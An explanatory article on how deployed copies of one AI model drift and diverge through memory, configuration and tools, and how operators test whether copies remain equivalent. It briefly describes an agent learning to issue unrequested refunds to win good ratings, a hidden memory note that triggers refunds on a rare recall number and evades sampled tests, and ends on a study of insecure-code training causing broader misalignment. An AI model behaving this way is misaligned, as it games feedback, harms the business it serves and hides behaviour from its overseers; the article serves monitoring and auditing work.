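# How Deployed Copies of an AI Model Diverge

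## What is copied when a model is deployed many times

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large file of numbers, called *weights*. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly and run it in many places at once. By 2026, companies were running their models as thousands of simultaneous agents, which are programs that look things up, change records and write code as well as answer questions. These agents can start out identical, but they then get different jobs, deal with different people and, in many products, keep notes that influence what they do next, so over time they may behave differently.

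*Drift* is the difference between an agent's current behaviour and its behaviour at the start, while *divergence* is the difference between two agents' behaviour at the same moment. Both matter for safety, because a test of one copy before release is less informative if the copies have since come to behave differently from it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) notes that research on jailbreaks and misalignment evaluates a "static snapshot" of a model, while a working agent keeps changing.

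### The parts of an agent

The weights define a function that takes in text, called the *context*, as a series of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could follow. The computer draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. The weights store none of the exchange, which is why *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls large language models (LLMs) "memory-less functions".

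Engineers turn a model into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary code called a *harness*. The harness builds the model's input text, processes its answers, calls outside tools and tracks progress. Van Duijn and colleagues express this as a formula: agentic LLM = LLM + harness.

One deployed agent, with its own configuration, memory and tools, is an *instance*, and all the instances of one model together are a *fleet*. The state of instance *i* at time *t* has five parts:

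(*W*, *Cᵢ*, *Mᵢ*(*t*), *Tᵢ*(*t*), *Xᵢ*(*t*))

- *W* is the weights. They carry neither an *i* nor a *t*, because every instance in the fleet uses the same ones all the time.
- *C* is the configuration, meaning whatever the operator sets before work begins: instructions, a personality file, rules, the list of permitted tools, the harness code, any role-specific training. If that training produces an *adapter* (a small set of extra weights on top of the shared ones), the adapter belongs here and *W* stays common.
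- *M* is the memory, the records that an instance writes during use and reads again in later sessions.
- *T* is the tools as they stand at the moment, together with the files and databases behind them. These can change while the configuration stays exactly as written.
- *X* is the current context.

Harness code alters a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, and that the company's engineers addressed this by adding context resets to the harness.

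Other writers cut the agent up a little differently. Shao and colleagues list model, memory, tools and workflow, the last of which falls under configuration here. The reason for giving the context a place of its own is that it disappears at the end of a session and the memory does not. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the interplay as two equations:

*aₜ* = π(*xₜ*, *R*(*Mₜ*, *xₜ*), *gₜ*)

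*Mₜ₊₁* = *U*(*Mₜ*, *xₜ*, *aₜ*, *oₜ*, *rₜ*)

The action *a* depends on the newest input *x*, what the reading function *R* fetches from memory, and the current goals *g*. The writing function *U* then updates the memory using the input, the action, the feedback *o* and any reward-like signal *r*. An instance's actions therefore affect what it remembers, which in turn affects its later actions. The policy π, normally a model with its prompt, has no time index, meaning that it stays fixed over time. In this scheme, an agent can change a great deal without any change to its weights.

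Instances usually share the same weights, *W*, but they need not. The update rule of Shao and colleagues allows experience to change any component, including the model. An instance that retrains its own weights no longer shares *W* with the rest and needs its own weights file.

### From loading the weights to the end of a session

Suppose a retailer starts a hundred customer-service instances at 8 a.m. from the same files. The files contain a page of instructions, the refund policy and definitions of three tools: look up an order, issue a refund, and hand over to a human colleague. Each instance has its own empty memory folder.

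To run a model, an operator loads its weights onto a set of chips. Each loaded copy is called a *replica*. A large service runs several replicas, and none is reserved for a particular instance.

Most agents put together the model's input in much the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process in detail for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a list of items that includes the tool definitions, the instructions, a description of the agent's permissions and a note on the local environment. OpenAI's server adds a system message at the top. Each item has a role that determines how much weight its content should have, with system first, then developer, user and assistant. The user's message comes at the end. For the retailer, that might be a customer writing that a kettle arrived broken.

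The replica processes the whole text and produces tokens that form either a reply or a tool request. If it requests a tool to look up the order, the harness runs the lookup, appends the request and result to the list, and sends everything to the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the customer. When she answers, the harness appends her answer too, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one.

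Prompts therefore keep growing, and every model has a limit on the tokens it can handle in one call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When a conversation passes a set threshold, Codex *compacts* it by replacing the history with a shorter list of items that represents it. So even within one session, the context may not be a full record of what happened.

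A *session* is one such continuous run with one working context. When the customer leaves, the harness stops sending the list, so the model no longer receives the conversation. The instance may still have written something to its memory, and its tools may have changed other systems, as with the refund now recorded in the order database.

### Why another copy costs so little

Qwen3-Coder-480B, one of the models that Shao and colleagues tested, has 480 billion weights, which take up 960 gigabytes at two bytes each. A long customer conversation of 20,000 tokens is about 80 kilobytes of English text, or about one twelve-millionth of that size. Running a model reads the weights without changing them, so one replica can work on requests from many instances at the same time, each with its own context. Giving each of a hundred instances its own copy of the weights would require a serious investment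 in hardware.

Memory and computing time limit how much traffic a replica can handle. While a replica works on a context, it stores intermediate results for every token, which take up far more memory than the text itself, and it needs computing time for every token it produces. The number of replicas therefore has to grow with the traffic. An idle instance is stored as a few files on a disk.

For the same reason, an instance can move between replicas. Codex sends the complete history with every request, rather than using the option to have the server store the previous response. Bolin writes that this is meant to keep requests "fully stateless", partly for customers who want OpenAI to retain no data. Any replica with the same weights could therefore handle the next request. The move doesn't change the instance's state, and the probabilities for what comes next stay the same apart from small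 rounding differences between chips and workloads.

Providers do have a reason to send related requests to the same replica. If two prompts open with exactly the same text, the replica can reuse its intermediate results for that opening. According to *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), the shared opening must be at least 1,024 tokens long, the results normally last five to ten idle minutes and an hour at most, and reused input is billed at half price. The service picks the machine using a code computed from roughly the first 256 tokens. The retailer's hundred instances all open with the same instructions, so many of their requests would tend to go to the same machine, which could reuse its results for the refund policy. Losing these stored results makes a request slower and more expensive, but the instance loses nothing, since any replica can compute them again from the text.

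Because copying a model is cheap, many copies now run at once. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic stated that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Raj's *AI is now building AI* both reported the figure. According to Mint, the company also analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If all of them came from those 30,000, each agent slot produced around a thousand decisions a day, which is a lot of experience for copies to differ in. The 30,000 figure does not separate long-lived instances from agents that run for only one task, so it does not show how many accumulate a history.

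Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected posts from more than 120,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, between 27 January and 9 March 2026. The agents were not strictly a fleet, because they did not have to run on the same model, but they shared part of their configuration. Once its owner had installed the Moltbook skill, each agent fetched the same instruction file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carried it out. The agents kept no memory between sessions.

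### Fresh starts and forks

A retailer that needs one more customer-service instance in the middle of the afternoon can start a fresh one from the morning's files, with an empty memory, or *fork* one that has been running since eight. Forking copies the instance together with its memory, and from then on the original and the copy have separate histories.

Forking a session partway through also requires copying its context. This is simple in a design like Codex's, because the harness already sends the whole history with each request. Sending the same history twice with different next messages creates two branches. In Bolin's description, some items, including the model's earlier reasoning and the output of compaction, reach the user's machine encrypted, and OpenAI's servers decrypt them. A branch can therefore continue on OpenAI's replicas, but elsewhere it would have to do without those items.

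Forking also requires that the history be stored somewhere safe. In many agents the harness runs inside the same *container* (a sealed-off software environment) as the files it works on, so, in the words of Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, "when the container dies, the run dies with it". The first version of Anthropic's Managed Agents service had this weakness, according to a talk page from the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026). The current version keeps the session as an append-only log outside both the harness and the container, so a new harness can continue from where a failed one stopped.

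A fork inherits an instance's mistakes along with its skills. If an instance writes an incorrect note at eleven, fifty forks made at noon all start with that note. Forks also share external systems such as an order database, so if an instance is forked halfway through a refund, both copies could pay it out.

Some developers prefer to give a new agent little or none of the earlier history. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) describes the approach of Clement Pang, who spent six months building a system for running many agents together. Before a long-running agent reaches compaction, a fresh agent can start, exchange some knowledge with it, and replace it. Pang also uses code reviewers that never saw the discussion behind the code, and found that they regularly spot an option the original agent had missed. This is one developer's experience and he gave no measurements, but it shows that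 a handover can lie anywhere between a fresh start and a fork, depending on how much of the old agent's memory is passed on.

### The hundred instances by evening

Twelve hours later each of the retailer's instances has dealt with its own run of customers.

| Part of the state | At eight in the morning | By evening |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | one shared file | the same, as long as the provider keeps serving one version |
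| Configuration | the same files | the same, unless the operator edits it |
| Memory | empty | can differ in every instance |
| Tools | three tools, one order database | normally the same tools; the database has changed for everyone |
| Context | the same opening text | differs from the first customer on; ends with the session |

The instances first diverge in their contexts. This would happen even if all hundred customers opened with the same sentence, because the computer samples each token at random, and one different word early in a reply can change the rest of the conversation. Two instances can word their replies differently and still be likely to behave the same way, so the test for equivalence has to allow for differences in wording.

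Memory carries differences between instances into the next day. Suppose instance 17 handled a run of complaints about damaged kettles. Du describes how a support agent might condense many such cases into a rule, such as offering an express replacement to customers whose goods arrived damaged within the last seven days. Suppose instance 62 had angrier customers, who gave it good ratings whenever it refunded them. Shao and colleagues describe nearly the same case, in which a service agent picks up the link between refunds and good feedback from its memory and begins to offer refunds to people who haven't asked for one. The next day, each instance's notes can be added to the context of a new session, where the same weights will process different text.

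Giving copies the same files does not guarantee that they start with the same text. When Codex first supported tools from outside servers, Bolin reports, a bug made it list those tools in varying order, so prompts that should have matched did not. Such servers can also change the tools they offer during a conversation. An operator who wants a hundred copies to start identically has to compare the text that reaches the model.

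If the retailer empties all hundred memory folders at night and the files, tools and weights have not changed, every instance returns to the state it was in at eight o'clock, except for what the order database now contains. Emptying the folders does not reverse the refunds that instance 62 gave away.

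## When two copies count as equivalent

By closing time, the retailer may want to know whether its hundred instances are still alike. Sending them all the same question and comparing the replies can't distinguish a changed instance from an unchanged one, because random sampling would have made the replies differ even at eight in the morning.

Calling two instances equivalent can mean that they run on the same weights, give the same output, or have the same probability of giving each possible output. In practice, two instances can be equivalent in one of these senses but not in another.

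The same weights can behave very differently depending on the text they receive. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player in this game earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more from mutual cooperation than from mutual betrayal. The instructions described a strategic player trying to maximise its payoff, and the researchers wrote this description as prose, a bullet list or a table. Changing only the format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but changed another model's by 1 point. Identical weights therefore don't establish that two copies will behave the same unless their configurations also match, possibly down to the layout.

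### Why exact copies give different answers

Requiring the same output is too strict a test of equivalence, because exact copies fail it. Suppose two runs whose texts have matched so far have a 99% chance of picking the same next token. The chance that a 500-token answer matches in full is then 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Half of such pairs will have diverged by the 69th token.

Most of this variation is deliberate. The model gives every possible next token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and the computer converts the scores into probabilities:

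*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/τ)

The number τ is the *temperature*, which the operator can usually set. If the top-scoring token scores one point more than the next one, it is about 2.7 times as likely at temperature 1 and about 148 times as likely at temperature 0.2. At temperature 0 the computer always takes the top-scoring token instead of sampling at random.

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on the model Qwen3-235B at this setting. The runs produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York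 City".

Identical copies of a model can answer the same question differently because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The answer a customer gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

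Thinking Machines found that a typical LLM gives exactly the same result every time it runs exactly the same batch. The differences therefore don't come from a chip's many cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, as engineers often assumed. Tiny rounding differences can change the chosen token only where two scores are almost tied, which is presumably what happened at "Queens".

When the company's engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new arithmetic was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for a thousand requests in a separate trial with a smaller model.

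A provider can therefore make exact copies reproducible, even with sampling switched on, provided both runs use the same random numbers. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying a provider's outputs, separates checks that use shared random numbers from checks that only compare distributions. But matching outputs exactly is useful only while both instances receive the same text. By evening, instances 17 and 62 have different notes in their contexts, so their replies can differ even if the notes don't change how either instance treats customers. Instances with a history therefore have to be compared by their probabilities instead of their exact outputs.

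### Measuring drift and divergence

The retailer can ignore differences in wording by sorting replies into groups, such as offering a refund, offering a replacement and handing over to a colleague. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) formalizes this approach. A function scores each output for some behaviour, and the probabilities of the scores form the model's *behaviour distribution*.

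A standard way to measure how far apart two distributions *P* and *Q* are is their *total variation distance*:

*d*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)| = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|

The sum runs over all outcomes *y*, and the maximum over all sets of outcomes *A*. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. The measure suits safety work because, as the version with the maximum shows, it limits how much any failure rate can differ between two instances. If they are 0.02 apart, their failure rates differ by at most two percentage points, whichever outcomes count as failures. Merging groups of outcomes can never increase the distance, but it can hide a difference, for example if polite and rude refunds are counted together.

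Write *Pᵢ,ₜ* for the behaviour distribution of instance *i* at time *t*, on a fixed set of test prompts. Then:

- the drift of instance *i* is *Dᵢ*(*t*) = *d*(*Pᵢ,ₜ*, *Pᵢ,₀*)
- the divergence between *i* and *j* is *Vᵢⱼ*(*t*) = *d*(*Pᵢ,ₜ*, *Pⱼ,ₜ*)
- the two have *starting equivalence* if *Vᵢⱼ*(0) = 0.

The prompts have to stay fixed because instance 62 has angrier customers and might pay out more refunds than instance 17 even if neither had changed. The test must not change the instance either. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools, and it switches off all such updates before testing for safety. The retailer could get the same effect by testing a fork of each instance and deleting it afterwards.

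Suppose the test message is the one about the broken kettle, and the instances respond as follows.

| | Refund | Replacement | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both instances at eight | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Instance 17 by evening | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Instance 62 by evening | 45% | 40% | 15% |

Instance 17 has drifted by ½(0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.15, and instance 62 by the same amount in another direction. The divergence between them is ½(0.25 + 0.25 + 0) = 0.25.

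Drift limits divergence. For any set of outcomes *A*, the difference between the two instances now is the sum of three changes:

*Pᵢ,ₜ*(*A*) − *Pⱼ,ₜ*(*A*) = [*Pᵢ,ₜ*(*A*) − *Pᵢ,₀*(*A*)] + [*Pᵢ,₀*(*A*) − *Pⱼ,₀*(*A*)] + [*Pⱼ,₀*(*A*) − *Pⱼ,ₜ*(*A*)]

None of the brackets can be larger than the matching total variation distance, whichever *A* one picks. This gives the triangle inequality:

*Vᵢⱼ*(*t*) ≤ *Dᵢ*(*t*) + *Vᵢⱼ*(0) + *Dⱼ*(*t*)

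The example satisfies the inequality, since 0.25 is below 0.15 + 0 + 0.15. The inequality also means the retailer doesn't have to compare every pair of instances. A hundred instances form 4,950 pairs, but if they all started equivalent and none has drifted by more than 0.05, no two can be more than 0.10 apart. The retailer can establish this with a hundred comparisons, one between each instance and the starting point.

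Comparing the instances only with each other can miss drift that they share. If something in the shared order database leads all hundred instances to behave as instance 62 does, every pair has a divergence of 0, but every instance has drifted by 0.15. Detecting this drift requires comparing the instances with a fixed reference.

Two copies can change in the same way and still match each other. This has probably happened among commercial *endpoints*, the network addresses at which providers serve models. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, comparing each with its own stored answers, and found lasting changes at eight. For one of the eight, the provider's public changelog confirms that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model. Two more served the same DeepSeek model at different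 companies, and Chauvin and colleagues think both companies may have swapped it for a newer version. If they did, comparing those two endpoints with each other after the swap would have shown that they agreed.

The reference can be a set of stored answers, as it was there, or a live copy that doesn't learn. Das and colleagues pair each self-updating agent with one that never updates, and say the agent has become misaligned if, on average, it satisfies safety constraints less often after its updates than before. That drop is a difference in the probability of one outcome, so it can't exceed the agent's drift on the same tasks. Comparing an instance with a live copy won't reveal that the provider has replaced the weights, however, because both change together. With stored answers, an operator can detect the replacement but can't tell whether new weights or new memories caused the change, so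 a careful operator would keep both kinds of reference.

Some researchers measure drift from an instruction instead of from earlier behaviour. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines *goal drift* as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. Low drift in the sense used here shows only that an early test result still applies. An agent that ignored its objective from the start and kept behaving the same way would have no drift in this sense, even though it would be failing at its job.

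### Testing whether two endpoints behave alike

Nobody can observe these distributions directly, so a tester collects answers from both copies and runs a *two-sample test*. The test calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets of answers came from the same distribution.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents such a test for customers who suspect that a provider has altered a model. The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy, then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where their tokens match. If answers from different sources match clearly less often than answers from the same source, the distributions differ. The tester can estimate how large a gap chance could produce by shuffling all the answers into two random groups and repeating the calculation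 many times.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each side, the test had a median *power* (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against alterations such as compressed weights and hidden watermarks. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 deviated from the weights Meta had published.

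The test can measure zero distance between two different distributions. For example, one endpoint might answer "refund today" half the time and "replace tomorrow" the other half, while another splits its answers equally between "refund tomorrow" and "replace today". Each word is equally common in its position at both endpoints, so the test measures no distance, even though the two never give the same answer.

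*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found two further weaknesses. On smaller models with compressed weights, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, about the rate at which a test at the 5% level would flag a difference by chance. The test could also report a large distance between instances of the same model running on different serving software. The paper treats this as a false result, which is correct if the test is meant to detect different weights. But the answers may well have had different distributions, and a customer who cares about behaviour would want to know.

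More recent tests need far fewer tokens. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which the two top-scoring tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, a very small change to the weights can break the tie, so the model's answers go from a mixture of the two tokens to only one of them. With five such prompts and three new answers to each, their method could score a model altered by a single training step as more changed than an unaltered one 87% of the time.

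*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with five questions, each asking for a choice from a short list, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models choose some options more often than others, and these preferences differ between models. The tester collects 50 answers to each question, compares them with 1,000 stored answers, and combines the five results so that a strong difference on one question counts even if the others show none. The test detected nearly all of 240 substitutions among 16 models. For the four models whose costs the researchers calculated, an audit cost less than five US cents.

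They also changed the configuration while keeping the model the same. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. DeepSeek Flash almost never passed after moderate changes, such as a request to answer in lower case or in a set format. GPT-6 Sol never passed after large changes, which included giving it a persona. A fleet whose instances have different role instructions could therefore fail this test as soon as it is deployed. Since the questions are about favourite numbers and colours, a failure wouldn't show whether the instances treat customers differently.

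A test sensitive enough to catch any change will also catch changes that don't matter. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* therefore sets a tolerance ε and raises an alarm only when the distance exceeds it. Its test is also *sequential*, meaning the tester can check the evidence after every batch without increasing the false alarm rate. An ordinary test at the 5% level, run on fresh answers every day for a month, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm on an instance that never changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) also accumulates evidence sequentially, using one fixed set of prompts for all endpoints.

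### How many trials a small difference takes

A test that finds no difference may simply have been too small. Suppose one instance passes a safety check 99% of the time and another 98%, so the second fails twice as often. The usual formula for the number of trials per side, for 80% power at the 5% level, is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Success rates of 0.99 and 0.98 give 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 trials for each instance. The tester would then expect about 23 failures from one instance and 46 from the other. With 100 trials each, the expected failures are one and two, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Halving the gap, to 99% against 98.5%, raises the requirement to about 7,700 trials for each instance.

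Some tests can identify a substituted model with only 250 requests because they use questions on which models differ a lot. Telling a 50% rate from an 80% rate takes only about 36 trials per side. A safety tester needs many more trials because the failures that matter are rare in a decent product.

If the tester already knows from a very large stored sample that the starting pass rate was 99%, only the instance under test needs new trials, and about 1,000 are enough. In a fleet, each instance that the tester wants to judge separately needs about 1,000 trials of its own.

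### Agreement on every test and a difference on a rare input

Suppose instances 17 and 62 assign the same probabilities to the possible answers to every question in the test set. Instance 62 has one extra note in its memory, an instruction to refund anyone who quotes a certain recall number, without looking up the order. Instance 17 always looks up the order. The recall number doesn't appear in any test question, but one customer in 100,000 quotes it.

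If both instances face the same mix of customers, in which message *x* has probability π(*x*), their overall distance is the average of their distances on each message:

*d* = Σ π(*x*) *dₓ*

On the recall message, *dₓ* is 1 because the instances never do the same thing. On every other message it is 0, so the average is 0.00001. A tester who drew messages at random from real traffic would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one recall. It is sensible to treat these two instances as equivalent for predicting tomorrow's total refunds.

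An average over ordinary traffic isn't appropriate for security, because customers choose what they write. Once they learn that the number produces a refund, more than one message in 100,000 will contain it. The appropriate measure for security is the largest *dₓ* over all inputs, which is 1 in this case. This stricter measure still satisfies the triangle inequality, because the inequality holds on each input, but the tester can no longer estimate the distance by sampling ordinary traffic.

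So whether two copies are equivalent depends on the set of inputs, how the outputs are grouped and the tolerance. Miao and colleagues include the set of inputs in their hypothesis that two endpoints have the same output distribution for every request in a specified set. For instances 17 and 62, this hypothesis is true of the retailer's test questions but false of everything a customer might type.

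No finite list of questions can cover that larger set, but comparing the instances' files sometimes can. If two instances have the same weights, configuration, memory, tools and context, they have the same output probabilities on every input, tested or not, apart from rounding. The retailer could rely on this at eight in the morning, but by evening the memories differ and the argument no longer applies. The tester could still compare the two memory folders, find the note about the recall, and see which question to add. This is easy with one extra note, but with thousands, several of which might matter only in combination, reading the files would be a much less reliable way to predict what the instance will do.

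## Configuring and training copies for different roles

The retailer's hundred instances start alike because they all do the same job. Most companies also need agents for other jobs, such as checking refund claims for fraud or ordering stock. An operator can adapt copies of one model to these roles by changing the text and tools they work with, or by training extra weights for each role.

### The files behind a role

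OpenClaw, an agent harness that appeared in November 2025, keeps most of an agent's configuration in plain text files that the owner can open and edit. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists about ten, of which three matter most here:

- SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, tone and boundaries. The harness loads it in every session.
- AGENTS.md holds the operating rules, including how the agent should use its memory. The harness loads this in every session too.
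- MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions that the agent has written down. It belongs only in private sessions with the owner.

The first two files are part of the configuration *C*, and MEMORY.md is part of the memory *M*. The agent also keeps a daily log, and OpenClaw recommends that it read today's and yesterday's entries when a session starts.

The harness puts the text of these files into the context, up to a limit. By default, OpenClaw cuts off each file at 20,000 characters and all of them together at 60,000, so the model may never receive a rule near the end of a long file. If a required file is missing, the harness inserts a note about it and continues. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* describes another harness that uses the same file names and assembles the context when a session starts, so edits take effect only from the next session. If an operator using that harness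 tightens a rule, instances already in long sessions will keep following the old one.

A new OpenClaw agent also helps configure itself during a one-time setup, which creates or updates another file with its name, manner and emoji. Because of random sampling, two agents that start with identical files could finish the setup with different identities. An operator who wants identical copies would do better to run the setup once and copy the result.

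### Instructions and permissions

A written rule only makes a forbidden action less likely. If the retailer's instructions forbid refunds above $100, an instance will usually comply, but an unusual conversation could still lead it to issue a larger one. If the refund tool itself rejects amounts above $100, the instance can't use it to issue a larger refund, whatever its context contains.

Permissions can therefore guarantee a difference between roles. If the fraud-checking instance cannot pay refunds and the customer-service instance pays one in 30% of the test conversations, the total variation distance between them is at least 0.30. But the guarantee covers only the routes the operator has closed. An instance without a refund tool but with write access to the order database might still record a refund there.

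Some OpenClaw settings are easy to mistake for enforced limits. The rules file has a section on tools, but this is only guidance and doesn't determine which tools the agent has. The agent can also open files elsewhere on the machine, outside its working folder, unless the owner turns on sandboxing.

Developers can protect an agent's personality file with an instruction or with file permissions. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reprints a SOUL.md that ends with an instruction not to modify it, which works only if the model obeys. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) denied their agents permission to write to the file.

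### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

To find out how much each part of the setup affects behaviour, Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents described earlier. A timer started each agent about every 20 minutes, for roughly 400 sessions per agent. One control agent used OpenClaw's default files and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four agents had a different personality file, four ran on a different model, and four had extra rules in AGENTS.md.

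Under the rules, two agents could post freely, two had to be cautious, and only one agent in each pair kept its memory.

| Agent | What was different | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | nothing | 92 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| Oracle | personality | 9 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Explainer | personality | 261 | 6 | 11 | 9 |
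| Contrarian | personality | 122 | 23 | 33 | 7 |
| Mirror | personality | 84 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | model | 216 | 2 | 16 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | model | 191 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | model | 96 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | model | 144 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Maverick | rules: free, memory | 89 | 19 | 6 | 8 |
| Drifter | rules: free, no memory | 66 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Sentinel | rules: cautious, memory | 85 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
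| Ghost | rules: cautious, no memory | 93 | 5 | 7 | 11 |

The personality file had the largest effect on length, with averages from 9 to 261 words, partly because the files contained instructions about length. Oracle's instructions were to prefer one precise sentence to a paragraph and never ask questions, Explainer's were to leave every idea "fully unpacked", and Contrarian's were to disagree. The agents kept to such instructions through hundreds of sessions on a live network. The results don't show that a personality file has as much effect on behaviour it doesn't mention, such as how an agent handles private data.

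With the same files, the models' averages ranged from 96 to 216 words. Swapping the model that runs an existing fleet of agents is therefore likely to change their behavior, even if their instructions stay the same.

The rules file had less effect on length, and the results for communities are hard to explain. Ghost's rules were to avoid joining new communities without careful thought and to prefer short replies. It posted in eleven communities, more than any other agent, and wrote the longest replies of the four agents with extra rules. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory doesn't form a habit of returning to the same places. But Drifter, which also had no memory, posted in only five.

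Chance may be a better explanation, because each setup had only one agent. The average for agent *k* with configuration *c* can be written as

*ȳ* = μ*꜀* + *uₖ* + *ē*

where μ*꜀* is the average that the configuration would produce across many copies, *uₖ* is how far this copy's history has taken it from that average, and *ē* is the remaining variation between sessions. Running 400 sessions makes *ē* small but leaves *uₖ* as it was. With one copy per configuration, nobody can tell μ*꜀* and *uₖ* apart.

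The data allow a rough estimate of the size of *uₖ*. If the extra rules had no effect on length, the four agents that had them would be equivalent to four copies of one configuration. Their averages have a standard deviation of about 12 words, so two such copies would typically differ by about 17. The 170-word gap between Explainer and the control is ten times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 120-word gap between Opus and GPT is also large. The gaps between the control and Drifter (26 words) and between the control and Mirror (8 words) could easily be due to chance. Four agents are too few for a good estimate, and copies that write at length may vary more, but attributing the small gaps in the table to configuration clearly requires more copies.

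The groups also received different timed prompts. The prompt for the control and the personality agents was to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", the model group's was just to engage with the platform, and the rules group's was to follow its operating rules. All four agents with extra rules disagreed less often than the control, and all four with other models disagreed more often. The different prompts could have caused some of these differences. Comparisons within a group avoid this problem because its members shared a prompt.

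### Training an adapter for a role

Instructions take up room in the context, and a model may not follow them reliably. An operator can instead train the model on examples of the role. Retraining all the weights would produce another full-size file for each role, so operators often train an adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the usual kind in *LoRA*, short for "low-rank adaptation".

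Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Suppose one matrix *W* has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA leaves *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

*A* has 16 rows and 4096 columns, and *B* has 4096 rows and 16 columns. The number 16 is the adapter's *rank*. Together the two matrices hold 2 × 16 × 4096 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as the original matrix.

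Given a list *x* of 4096 numbers, the computer calculates *Wx* as before. It also multiplies *x* by *A* to get 16 numbers, multiplies those by *B* to get 4096 numbers again, and adds the result to *Wx*. Everything the adapter contributes passes through those 16 numbers, so the adapter can't make every change that full retraining could.

*B* normally starts as all zeros, so *BA* is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. Training then changes only *A* and *B*. Two copies with untrained adapters are therefore equivalent, and any later difference between them comes from their training.

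Adapters let a fleet support many roles with little extra memory. A model with 128 matrices of this size would need 128 × 131,072 adapter numbers per role, the same as one full matrix, which take up about 34 megabytes at two bytes each. Adapters for a hundred roles would fit in 3.4 gigabytes. A replica can load *W* once and add the right *BA* for each request, so instances with different roles can still share a replica. Here the operator trains the adapter before deployment and doesn't change it afterward, whereas an adapter that keeps training during use stores experience.

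### When training for one task changes other behaviour

An adapter with 0.8% as many parameters as the model can change much more than 0.8% of the model's behaviour, including behaviour unrelated to the role. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code and not mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming.

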